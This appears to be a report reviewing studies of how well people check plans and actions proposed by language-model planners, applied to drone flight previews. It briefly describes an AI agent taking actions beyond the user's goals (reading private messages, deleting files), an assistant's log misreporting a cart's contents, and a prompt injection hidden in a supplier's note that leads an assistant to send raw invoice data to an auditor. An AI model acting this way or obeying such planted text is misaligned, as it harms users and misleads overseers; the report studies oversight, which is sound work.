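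Airline dispatchers have also used route-suggesting software in their normal work. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of an artificial-intelligence tool's suggestions, according to the journalist Karen Kwon in *Aerospace America*. That rate may look reassuring beside NASA's wildfire simulation, in which nine of the pilots followed every recommendation.

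The 32% acceptance rate doesn't measure how well the dispatchers checked, because it counts good and bad suggestions together. Dispatchers who refused might have had sound reasons or been too busy to consider a change. A dispatcher who declines a suggestion can send the aircraft on a conventional route, but a drone operator who rejects the only plan on the screen has nothing to fly, so drone operators may well accept more of what they are offered. To learn how well dispatchers checked, the airline would need experts to grade every suggestion without knowing which ones had been accepted, then compare the grades of the accepted 32% with those of the rest.

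## How well do people check plans made by language models?

Most of the aids that pilots judged followed fixed rules. People have asked language models for plans only since about 2023, and most tests of how well people check those plans have used errands and puzzles, not flights. Some of these tests closely resemble a drone planner's confirmation step, because participants read a plan and could edit, accept or reject it before anything happened.

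### Editing a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 online recruits the same six errands to hand to an assistant built on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each errand and carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into a single action. Before the assistant carried out the plan, 121 participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps, while the other 127 had to use the plan as written. About half of each group could also correct the assistant's actions while it worked.

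The researchers chose three errands with a faulty first plan and three with a sound one. Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Errand | First plan | Trusted it (people who couldn't edit) | Errand succeeded, no editing | Errand succeeded, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 84% | 0% | 12% |
| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 84% | 75% | 70% |
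| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% | 12% |

On average, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the faulty ones and 87% of the sound ones, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. The researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, but it didn't improve the match between trust and plan quality.

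The comparison is a little harsh, because some plans the researchers rated as faulty still worked. The credit card plan succeeded three times out of four. The currency plan is a cleaner test, since it never worked unless somebody changed it. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, so the assistant made one and skipped the other. The tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, yet 84% trusted the plan.

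With editing, 14 of 121 people (12%) completed the currency errand. This required noticing the fault, repairing it and getting the assistant to carry out the repaired plan, so a few more people may have noticed the fault but failed at a later stage. A drone plan could contain the same fault. If the software performs one action per step, then given the step "fly to the west side and take a photo", the drone might fly there without taking a photo. An operator who reads the step would see both parts of the request and have no reason to object.

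Editing also damaged sound plans. The success rate for the alarm errand fell from 92% to 79%, a statistically significant drop. The earlier formula for the share of plans that fly with a fault, p(1 − d), leaves this out. If h is the share of sound plans that the reviewer spoils, the formula becomes

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h.

If 10% of plans are faulty, and reviewers repair 12% of those but spoil 14% of the sound ones, as with the alarms, then 21% of plans fly with a fault, about twice as many as with no review. The other two sound plans lost only about three points each, which could be chance. But even if reviewers spoil only 3% of sound plans, 11.5% of plans fly with a fault, still slightly more than with no review.

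Participants pressed the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some found the plans too detailed. A drone operator who shortens a plan in the same way might delete a pause that keeps the camera steady or a waypoint that takes the drone around a mast. Operators can avoid this risk by rejecting the plan instead of editing it, or by having the software check the plan again after an edit.

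Correcting the assistant while it worked helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 23% of people who could step in succeeded, compared with 5% of those who couldn't. Across all errands, 235 of 717 sound plans ended in a wrong result, nearly half of them because the assistant filled in a wrong detail such as a date or an amount. A drone planner that shows a text plan first and generates coordinates later could fail the same way. For example, the operator might approve "60 m above the ground", and the model might then set the altitude to 60 m above the launch point.

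People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more, but they were no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. Editing a plan increased mental demand and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in it without making their judgments more accurate.

GPT-3.5 is much weaker than the models available in 2026, so a current planner would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. That would lower p, but it wouldn't make the remaining mistakes easier to see.

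### Does a revised plan deserve more trust?

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured trust and accuracy separately. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, with steps such as "Robot1 moves from room1 to room2". Each participant saw two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. Of these three, one gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let the participant ask for a revision.

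All of the conventional planner's plans were correct, but participants accepted only 88% of them and rejected the other 12%. They judged 76% of the basic language-model planner's plans correctly. If they rejected its sound plans at the same rate, they would have caught about 64% of its faulty ones, because the average of 88% and 64% is 76%. The pilots who saw the route between two storms had a detection rate of 60%. But the robot puzzles were easier to check than a flight, because the screen showed where every ball started and where it had to go. Checking a flight plan can require knowing about something missing from the map, such as a power line.

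With explanations, accuracy rose from 76% to 88%, a significant difference. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. For a faulty plan, the explanation might be that the robot had failed to move ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. Participants still got 12% wrong after reading the explanations. The result shows that people do better when given the correct answer. A drone planner that could reliably write such explanations could also repair its plans, so the experiment is poor evidence that a model's explanations of its own plans would help people check them.

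For a revision, the participant chose one of two lines in the plan, and the same model rewrote everything from that line onwards. With revisions, participants judged 69% of the plans correctly, compared with 76% without, although the difference could be due to chance. Their trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale, while their trust in the basic planner fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model can gain trust without planning better. They suggest that people may assume a revision has fixed the plan and so read it less critically.

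That could easily happen with drones. As with the operator who moved the landing point, the requested change can look right on the map even though something else in the plan has also changed.

The evidence that revisions raise trust is thin, though. The rise wasn't significant, and the comparison was biased toward the revised plans. After judging a plan from the basic planner, participants learned whether it was right and then rated their trust again. Half of the time, the plan was wrong. The researchers describe no such feedback for the revised plans, so participants may have trusted the revising planner more only because nobody told them about its mistakes.

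### Approving one action at a time

A planner can also ask for approval of each action instead of the whole plan. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The user's goals required eleven of the actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

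One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 actions that exceeded the task (40.3%) and denied about 6% of the required actions. Each decision took around eight seconds, close to the 7.5 seconds NASA's pilots spent on a preview.

Not all of the 96 approvals were clear mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but many travelers might welcome it. Excluding the call, the group still approved 66 of 204 actions (32%), including 12 approvals to permanently delete an old work timesheet and seven to announce publicly that the user was traveling.

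The study's two other approval rates look worse, but neither is directly comparable with the 40.3%. In a second group, the model approved eight required actions by itself and asked participants about the other ten. They approved 142 of 308 excessive actions (46.1%). Everyone in this group judged the same seven excessive actions, but these made up seven of ten requests instead of seven of 18, which may have changed how participants judged each one.

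The third group approved 133 of 199 (66.8%), but its members could choose which kinds of request they faced. They first set a rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things: always allow, always ask or never allow. The assistant requested approval only under an "ask" rule. Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private data could choose "never" and face no requests about it, so the people who did face them were probably more willing to agree. Over half of this group also joined after random assignment had ended.

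A fairer figure for the third group counts all 245 excessive actions, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically. The assistant carried out 148 of them (60%), still well above 40.3%, so the rules protected people less than requesting approval for every action. The experiment can't show why, because the groups differed in several ways.

Before the scripted day began, participants in this group described what they would want in sample situations. When an action matched one that they had said the assistant should never take, and their own rule was to ask, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases, which suggests that stated preferences can be weak. A drone operator may likewise say that no flight should ever cross the playground and then approve one that does because it's 9 a.m. and the playground is empty. The approval record wouldn't show whether this was good judgment or a lapse.

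Yan's single-author preprint describes a simulation with no real money or data at stake. But the 60% detection rate is far higher than the 12% of people who repaired the currency plan, and one likely reason is that the faults differed. The approval requests described the excessive action in plain words, including the amount or the recipient. The currency fault was two sensible transactions in the wrong place, which only someone who remembered a formatting rule could find. A drone plan can contain both kinds of fault. Most people can recognize "Fly over the school" as a fault as soon as they read it, but a wrong altitude reference looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the setting does.

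### Do experts do better?

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing small tasks for pay, so a licensed drone operator might reasonably object that the results are weak evidence about professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) provide some support for that objection. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, they reviewed studies of software that recommends a conclusion and explains it, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't.

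Whether a study found bias seems to depend on who took part. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested experts on tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

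The count is unreliable because the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten. A tally also gives small studies, which can miss real effects, the same weight as large ones. Most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are hard to check, so the task may explain part of the apparent effect of expertise. Still, the studies suggest that people check better when they understand the subject and care about the result, and the pattern is clear enough to take seriously.

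Experts have this problem too, as the false fire warning showed with airline pilots. More recent examples come from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice from software made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw a computer's estimate. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

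Those 560 assessments include many in which the computer was right, so when it was wrong, the experts must have switched to its answer more than 7% of the time. But they had made their own estimate first, which a drone operator reviewing a finished plan has usually not done. Time pressure made the errors from these switches larger but didn't make the switches more frequent.

This evidence suggests that licensed operators have a real but limited advantage. They know that a route near an airfield needs a second look, and they may lose their license or a client if the flight goes wrong. By a rough estimate, corrections by drone operators in the rescue simulation removed at least two thirds of the failures that a reviewer could have prevented. But while a license shows that its holder has learned the flying rules, it doesn't show that they can find a wrong parameter in item 14 of a file they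 didn't write. Their advantage should be largest for faults in airspace, weather and battery use, and smaller for faults in how the software encodes the plan.

The outlook for consumers is less encouraging because they resemble the participants in the errand and permission studies, who let through many plain faults and nearly all the technical ones. Owners of a new drone have more to lose than paid volunteers, so they may read the preview more carefully, but that won't help them with an altitude reference they have never heard of. They may do well at catching a wrong location, since a person photographing their own roof will recognize the wrong house on a map at once, while a professional who has never visited the street might not.

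### Fluent plans with plausible errors

The conventional planner in Chen's robot study either returned a correct plan or reported that no solution existed. A language model rarely reports that a task is impossible. If an operator asks for more filming than the battery allows, it can still produce a tidy numbered plan with a takeoff, six passes and a landing. The neat layout comes from the model's writing ability and makes the plan look finished whether or not the battery will last. He and colleagues suspect that their participants trusted faulty plans because the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the errand required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

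Programmers face a similar problem when they check code written by language models. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding assistant that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes code with a defect that passed every check. Participants easily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed every check and stayed confident, sometimes after general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect and sometimes after misreading evidence of it. Most faults in a drone plan also cause no visible failure before takeoff, so an operator may not notice a wrong altitude until the drone is flying.

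It's also hard to guess where a language model's mistakes will be. The model may lay out a complicated survey grid correctly and then get the landing point wrong, but an operator with limited time would probably check the grid. Mistakes on easy tasks don't seem to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people a tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, and errors on the easiest diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on the hardest.

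The language model often writes the plan summary too, and this weakens the summary as evidence. Suppose that 10% of plans put the drone on the wrong side of the bridge. The operator asked for the west side, and the model, which has that request in front of it, writes "west side" in the summary of 98% of the sound plans and 95% of the faulty ones. After reading "west side", the operator should still think that the chance of a fault is

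(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%.

The operator has learned almost nothing from reading the summary. If software wrote the summary from the waypoints instead, and "west side" appeared in the summaries of only 2% of faulty plans, the chance of a fault would fall to about 0.2%, even though the operator would see the same words. These figures are invented, but they show why the source of a summary can matter more than its clarity.

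People sometimes believe a language model's incorrect account of its own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an assistant that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The assistant's log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart displayed in the browser held only two.

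In another task, the participants wanted a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts produced a wrong list, usually because the assistant hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. A log of the assistant's actions has no entry for a page it never opened, so a person could read every line and find nothing wrong. A drone planner's log would have the same gap if the planner never looked up temporary flight restrictions.

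When participants in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it by pointing to the reasonable steps the assistant had taken. A drone operator could defend a bad route the same way, by pointing out that the planner found a bridge, checked the wind, chose a safe height and added a return flight. Those steps all sound right, but they don't establish that the planner found the right bridge.

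## Which plan summaries help operators catch errors?

An operator's chance of catching a fault depends partly on what the planner shows, because even the most careful reader can't find a fault that the preview leaves out. An overhead map, for example, doesn't show height, and the browser assistant's log had no entry for a page it never opened.

No published experiment appears to have compared a map, an altitude profile and a written summary for catching errors in drone routes. Olson and Sarter compared text with graphic displays, but they tested airline pilots reading clearances. A worked example can show which errors each format makes visible. Several experiments have tested how people respond when software also gives reasons, expresses uncertainty or describes consequences.

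### A 60 m square with four faults

Suppose an operator wants to film an open hillside pasture with a camera that points out of the drone's right side. The request is "Fly a 60 m square at 20 m, turning right at each corner, then come back and land." The operator stands 20 m south of the square's south-west corner. The ground rises evenly from the south side of the square to the north side, which is 25 m higher than the launch point.

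A sound mission file measures the altitude from the terrain, sends the drone to the south-west corner, takes it clockwise around the square and brings it back to land. The route is 280 m long. Now put one fault into each of four copies of that file:

1. The altitude is 20 m above the launch point instead of 20 m above the terrain. Along the north side, the path runs 5 m below the surface. The drone never gets that far, because it hits the hillside 48 m along the west side.
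2. The sides are 60 feet (18 m) long. The drone flies around less than a tenth of the area.
3. The corners are in reverse order, so the drone turns left at each one. The camera films everything except the pasture.
4. The file ends when the drone is back at the south-west corner, with no return or landing. The drone would probably hover there until the operator took over or the battery ran low.

The least useful preview is a sentence that restates the request, such as "The drone will fly a 60 m square at 20 m, turning right at each corner, then return and land." If the language model writes it from the request, the sentence is the same for the correct file and all four faulty ones. An operator can use it to catch a misheard request, such as 16 m for 60 m, but not later errors.

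Software can write a similar sentence from the mission file instead. For the copy with short sides, it would read "Climb to 20 m above the terrain, fly a square with 18 m sides, turning right, then return and land," which shows the operator the wrong number. For the reversed corners, the sentence would contain "turning left". For the underground path, it would contain "20 m above the launch point", which is accurate but would alarm only an operator who remembers the slope. If the landing is missing, the sentence ends early, which people easily overlook. Software could prevent this by always ending with the drone's final state, such as "The flight ends with the drone hovering at 20 m."

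After seeing misleading status messages in their failed trials, Ramos Silva and Burke proposed the related principle that the component holding the mission's state should also report its status. They were writing about reports during flight, and the equivalent for a preview is to generate the summary from the mission file.

The underground path looks correct on a map. The wrong size of the 18 m square is hard to notice, especially if the map zooms in to fit the route and the grass has no buildings or fences for scale. The only clue is that the line from the launch point to the first corner is slightly longer than a side, when it should be a third as long. Reversing the corners leaves the outline the same and changes only the numbers and direction arrows. If the return is missing, the only difference is that the map has no landing marker, because the line back to the launch point would lie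 on top of the line out.

An altitude profile drawn over the terrain makes an underground path obvious because the route line runs into the ground line. If the landing is missing, the route line ends in midair. The short sides shorten the horizontal axis from 280 m to 113 m, which an operator could notice but probably wouldn't. Left turns make the climb start 60 m later, and hardly anyone would interpret that correctly.

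A table with limits puts each planned value next to its permitted range. The row for the lowest height above ground would show −5 m against a minimum of, for example, 10 m. The row for the last action would show a waypoint where the limit requires a landing. But a drone can safely fly a square of any size in either direction, so neither the short sides nor the left turns break a limit. The 18 m side length appears only if the table has a row for it, and even then without a warning.

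The code or raw mission file contains all four faults because it determines the flight. A programmer might quickly spot a conversion from feet, but to find the wrong altitude reference, they would have to know what one setting does and remember the slope.

A simulated flight shows the operator if the drone hits the hillside, turns left or hovers at the end instead of landing. At 5 m/s the route takes about a minute, so an operator who stops watching after 40 seconds won't see whether the drone lands. If the simulator assumes flat ground, it won't reveal a wrong altitude reference, because the drone completes the square without hitting anything.

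A simulation can also show a plan accurately but fail to predict what happens in the air. In the first of Ludwig and colleagues' live flights, one drone missed its final waypoint, which the researchers link to the wind. The automatic return depended on reaching that waypoint, so someone had to override the drone manually. The plan included the return, so an accurate preview of the file would not have caused concern.

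The table below comes from analyzing what each preview contains, not from an experiment. "Yes" means the fault appears on the screen as something plainly different from the request or plainly unsafe. "With care" means the operator has to measure, compare or remember something to notice the fault.

| Preview | Path underground | 60-foot sides | Left turns | No return or landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
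| Sentence restating the request | No | No | No | No |
| Sentence generated from the mission file | With care | Yes | Yes | With care, or yes if it always gives the final state |
| Map with numbers and arrows | No | With care | With care | With care |
| Altitude profile over terrain | Yes | With care | No | Yes |
| Table with limits | Yes | With care | No | Yes |
| Code | With care | With care | With care | With care |
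| Simulated flight | Yes, with real terrain | With care | Yes | Yes, if watched to the end |

The sentence from the mission file and the altitude profile together reveal all four faults, and an operator could read both in less time than the simulation takes. The map is less useful here only because none of the four faults puts the square in the wrong place. If the planner had picked the neighbor's pasture, the map would be the best preview and the profile might look fine. Developers would have to know which faults their planner tends to make before deciding what to show.

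The analysis gives an upper limit on how much each preview can help, because an operator still has to look at the preview and understand it. But the results are consistent with Astu and colleagues' finding that a software checker did far better with both the code and the simulated flight than with either alone.

### Reasons and doubts

Previews like these show what the drone will do. Researchers have spent more effort on adding explanations of why the software recommends a plan. They use "transparency" to mean how much the software shows of its reasons, its uncertainty and the outcome it predicts.

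*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions. Participants also received patrol reports, news about the vehicles and instructions from a commander, but only some of these messages mattered for choosing a plan.

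The display came in three versions. The simplest showed only the plan. The second added the reasons for the plan, such as the speed and coverage of the chosen vehicles, in a text box and a graphic with colored wedges. The fullest also listed uncertainties, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense department, reports that participants who saw the reasons for recommendations accepted 87% of the right ones and rejected 67% of the wrong ones. Without reasons, the rates were about 76% and 55%, calculated from the increases in the review. Adding the uncertainty raised them to 89% and 81%. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

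If 10% of plans were faulty, a reviewer with these rates would approve about 4.5 faulty plans of every 100 plans reviewed when shown the plan alone, and about 1.9 when also shown the reasons and uncertainty. The number of sound plans rejected would fall from about 22 to 10. However, participants who rejected the recommendation always had a second plan to choose.

A larger experiment with a similar task had a less encouraging result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. The software's recommendation was right 75% of the time, and the students knew it was only "reasonably reliable". They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they had chosen correctly.

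In half of the missions, a graph showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. When the software overlooked a condition, the condition's symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the two.

With the graph, students accepted more of the right recommendations, but they rejected no more of the wrong ones.

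| What the software showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Mercado and colleagues: with reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues: with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| Student experiment: importance of each factor | 86% | 72% |
| Student experiment: with the full calculation | 91% | 73% |

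One table in the student paper swaps the 86% and the 91%, but the paper's text and a more detailed table agree on the order given here. Students also decided about a second faster with the graph and trusted the software more. The paper presents this as strong support for transparency, which is fair if the aim is to have people use good advice. But a confirmation step is mainly meant to stop bad plans, and the graph did almost nothing to help with that. Students did reject fewer sound recommendations with the graph (9%, down from 14%), which would make the step less annoying.

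The two experiments may differ because of where the mistakes were. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information in the Mercado experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could therefore notice that the information didn't favor the recommended plan. In the student experiment, the explanation contained the mistake too, so the graph neatly presented a wrong calculation.

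Having a language model explain its own plan is closer to the student experiment. If the model plans for a flat pasture when the ground is not flat, its explanation will repeat the mistake, as in "20 m gives a clear view and leaves plenty of room above the grass." This comparison is an inference, since the experiments also differed in their displays, number of missions and share of wrong recommendations.

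Other results are also mixed. The student paper cites reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), in which more transparency was associated with more accurate use of automation without added time or workload. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which transparency lowered the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected. A 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues is the most relevant to a reliable planner. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice from software they knew was less reliable, but not from software they knew was highly reliable. The researchers suspected that people hadn't looked closely at the extra information when they expected the advice to be right.

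Most of this evidence comes from students and volunteers. According to the student paper, studies with experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear power plants and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance. The paper doesn't report whether the experts rejected more wrong advice or only accepted more good advice.

### Does a confidence label help?

A planner could display a confidence level instead of an explanation. In the 2024 experiment, the software labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for half of the students. Highly confident recommendations were right 90% of the time and somewhat confident ones 60% of the time, and the students knew these figures.

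Students paid attention to the confidence labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong recommendations when the software was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they did no better overall than students without labels. Of the 25 wrong recommendations in 100 missions, 20 had the lower label and five had the higher one. Students with labels missed about five of the 20 and two of the five, or seven in all, and students without labels also missed about seven.

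The confidence labels changed where errors occurred but did not reduce them. For a drone planner, this shift could be harmful, because an operator would check least carefully when the software was wrong but reported high confidence. A language model that has misread "60 m" as 60 feet would not necessarily report low confidence.

Labels have helped when they separated good advice from bad more sharply. The student paper contrasts its result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% when it was low. Some pilots always did the opposite of low-confidence advice, which was usually right. Pilots who saw the changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who were told only the aid's overall reliability. A drone planner whose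 low-confidence plans were wrong three times out of four shouldn't present them for approval.

The uncertainty statements in the Mercado experiment, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", identified something participants could look into. With a label like "Somewhat confident", an operator knows to check harder but not what to check. For the pasture, a comparable statement would be "The terrain data may be wrong by up to 10 m on this slope", which gives the operator a reason to check the hill.

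Displaying uncertainty doesn't always help, though. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They understood its reasoning and likely next state best when the display showed its reasons and predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, using half-transparent blocks and blurred areas, that advantage was no longer significant. The format may be part of the explanation, since half-transparent blocks take some effort to interpret.

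### Fewer checks with more explanation

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, also tested different amounts of explanation, using a planner that NASA developed for emergency diversions. Twelve airline pilots played the part of a dispatcher on the ground. In each of six scenarios, they had to find an airport for six aircraft under time pressure.

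The planner always recommended an airport and runway. In some scenarios it also gave the chance of landing on the first attempt, and in others it gave that chance and explained what it was based on, such as the weather on the route or at the airport. Pilots could always open the airport's weather broadcast and the approach charts, which the planner had used to make its recommendation.

With more explanation, pilots trusted the planner more and accepted its recommendation more often. They were also less likely to open the weather or charts, or to look at other airports. Sadler and colleagues conclude that transparency is important for helping people rely on automated recommendations.

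The same finding can be read as a warning, because if the planner had used an outdated weather report, the pilots with the fullest explanation would have been the least likely to open the current one. The experiment did not measure how often pilots catch errors, because it included no wrong recommendations. The recommended airport was always the best one by the planner's own calculation.

Pilots checked more when the planner's best option was risky. For half of the aircraft, the best available airport offered a 40% to 65% chance of landing on the first attempt, compared with at least 80% for the others. The extra checking was sensible, but it depended on a visible sign of danger. The drone with the 18 m square has no such sign, because a small square is at least as safe as a large one.

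The percentages also needed interpretation. The planner's "55% chance of success" meant a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt. Someone who took the other 45% for the chance of a crash would make a very different decision. A plan summary that reads "Risk: 12%" would have the same problem unless it named the risk.

### When one more line makes people careless

Wright and colleagues (2016), also in Bhaskara's review, tested whether giving reasons for a suggestion can prevent complacency. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering radio messages and watching for threats. The software sometimes suggested changing the route. It gave the suggestion alone, with a reason ("Activity in area: Dense Fog"), or with both the reason and the age of the report ("Time of Report: 1 [h]").

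Participants accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason than when they saw the suggestion alone. This improvement disappeared when they also saw the age of the report. The number of correct suggestions they rejected didn't differ among the three versions.

Bhaskara interprets this as a sign that too much information encourages complacency, but a single short line is hardly too much to read. Wright and colleagues thought the line had created ambiguity, because participants couldn't tell what a one-hour-old report of fog meant for their decision. On this view, plan summaries should leave out any detail that the operator can't use. For example, "Terrain data from 2019" would puzzle most operators, but adding "before the quarry opened" would tell them what to look for.

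Trust tended to be lowest when participants saw the reason alone, which is when they accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, and highest when they also saw the age of the report. Choosing a version by trust ratings would have led to the wrong one, although the pattern was slight and the three versions didn't differ significantly overall. The NASA pilots also reported more trust as they checked less, and the students reported more trust without catching more mistakes. In the Mercado experiment, however, trust and correct rejections rose together. A company that chooses the preview its operators trust most might therefore end up with one with which they catch more, fewer or the same number of errors. Similarly, people may trust a revised plan more without good reason.

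### Explanations that make checking cheaper

These results make more sense if an explanation can make a plan easier to check or make it sound right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, according to which explanations can increase overreliance unless they reduce the effort of verification.

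The cost argument applies directly to the $2,000 drone in the earlier example. A two-minute check cost $1.20 of the operator's time and was just worthwhile if one plan in 1,000 was wrong. If a better preview cuts the check to 20 seconds, it costs $0.20. With the same 60% detection rate, checking is then worthwhile even if only one plan in 6,000 is wrong:

$0.20 = (1/6,000) × 0.6 × $2,000.

An operator who was sensibly skipping the check now has a reason to do it.

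For the pasture, an explanation that makes the plan easier to check might read "Lowest height above ground: −5 m, on the north side" and link to that point in the altitude profile. The operator can confirm it in a few seconds. An explanation that only persuades might read "I chose 20 m to capture the whole pasture while keeping a safe distance from obstacles." To check that, the operator would have to do all the work they would have done without the explanation.

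A practical test of an explanation is whether it could also accompany a faulty plan. A remark that the drone keeps a safe distance would fit a path that runs underground as well as a sound one, so it shouldn't affect the operator's decision. A stated height of −5 m would help the operator catch the error, because it could appear only with a faulty plan. Sometimes a persuasive explanation also contains a checkable fact, and operators may accept the whole explanation because that fact is right.

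This account fits most of the evidence, but nobody has tested it on drone plans. In the Mercado experiment, people could quickly compare the facts with the mission, and they rejected more wrong recommendations. To find a symbol missing from their graph, the students had to search the map, and they may have used the graph to decide faster instead. The explanation didn't help the NASA pilots read the charts any faster, so the recommendation was equally easy to verify at every level, and they checked less.

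### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested a screen designed to make checking easier. They start from the problem that someone approving one action at a time can miss a violation that depends on earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

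A wrong altitude reference is similar. The operator asked for an altitude of 20 m, "above launch point" is a common setting, and the north-west corner is in the right place, so each item looks correct on its own. Someone can notice the error only by considering all three together with the height of the ground.

The new screen quotes the user's original instruction, lists the exact action awaiting approval, and states the combined effect in a sentence or two, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows ..." The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and has to judge whether the action is forbidden because the screen doesn't label it. Monitoring software writes the statement from those records and never uses the assistant's own account.

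Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each judged 12 requests in office tasks, half of them harmful. The first of the four screens had only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also had the user's instruction and a full log of events in chronological order. The fourth, the consequence screen, contained the same facts as the log, arranged around their effect.

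| Screen | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Instruction and log of events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| Instruction and consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging them by consequence reduced harmful approvals by another eight percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain. After adjustment for differences among tasks and participants, the plausible range ran from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Reviewers did decide about five seconds faster than with the log, as expected from a check that takes less effort.

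Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests with each richer screen, so some of the gain may come from greater caution. Half of the requests in the study were harmful. If only 10% were, reviewers with the same error rates would judge 85% of requests correctly with the consequence screen and 87% with the short description. Per 100 requests, those using the consequence screen would approve 2.4 harmful ones instead of 5.5, but reject about 13 harmless ones instead of 7.5. For drones this is usually a good trade, since a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes and a missed fault may destroy the aircraft.

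Reviewers still approved seven of 30 harmful requests in which the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. A drone operator might likewise miss that a late change of landing point would alter the route and increase battery use enough for the battery to run out over water.

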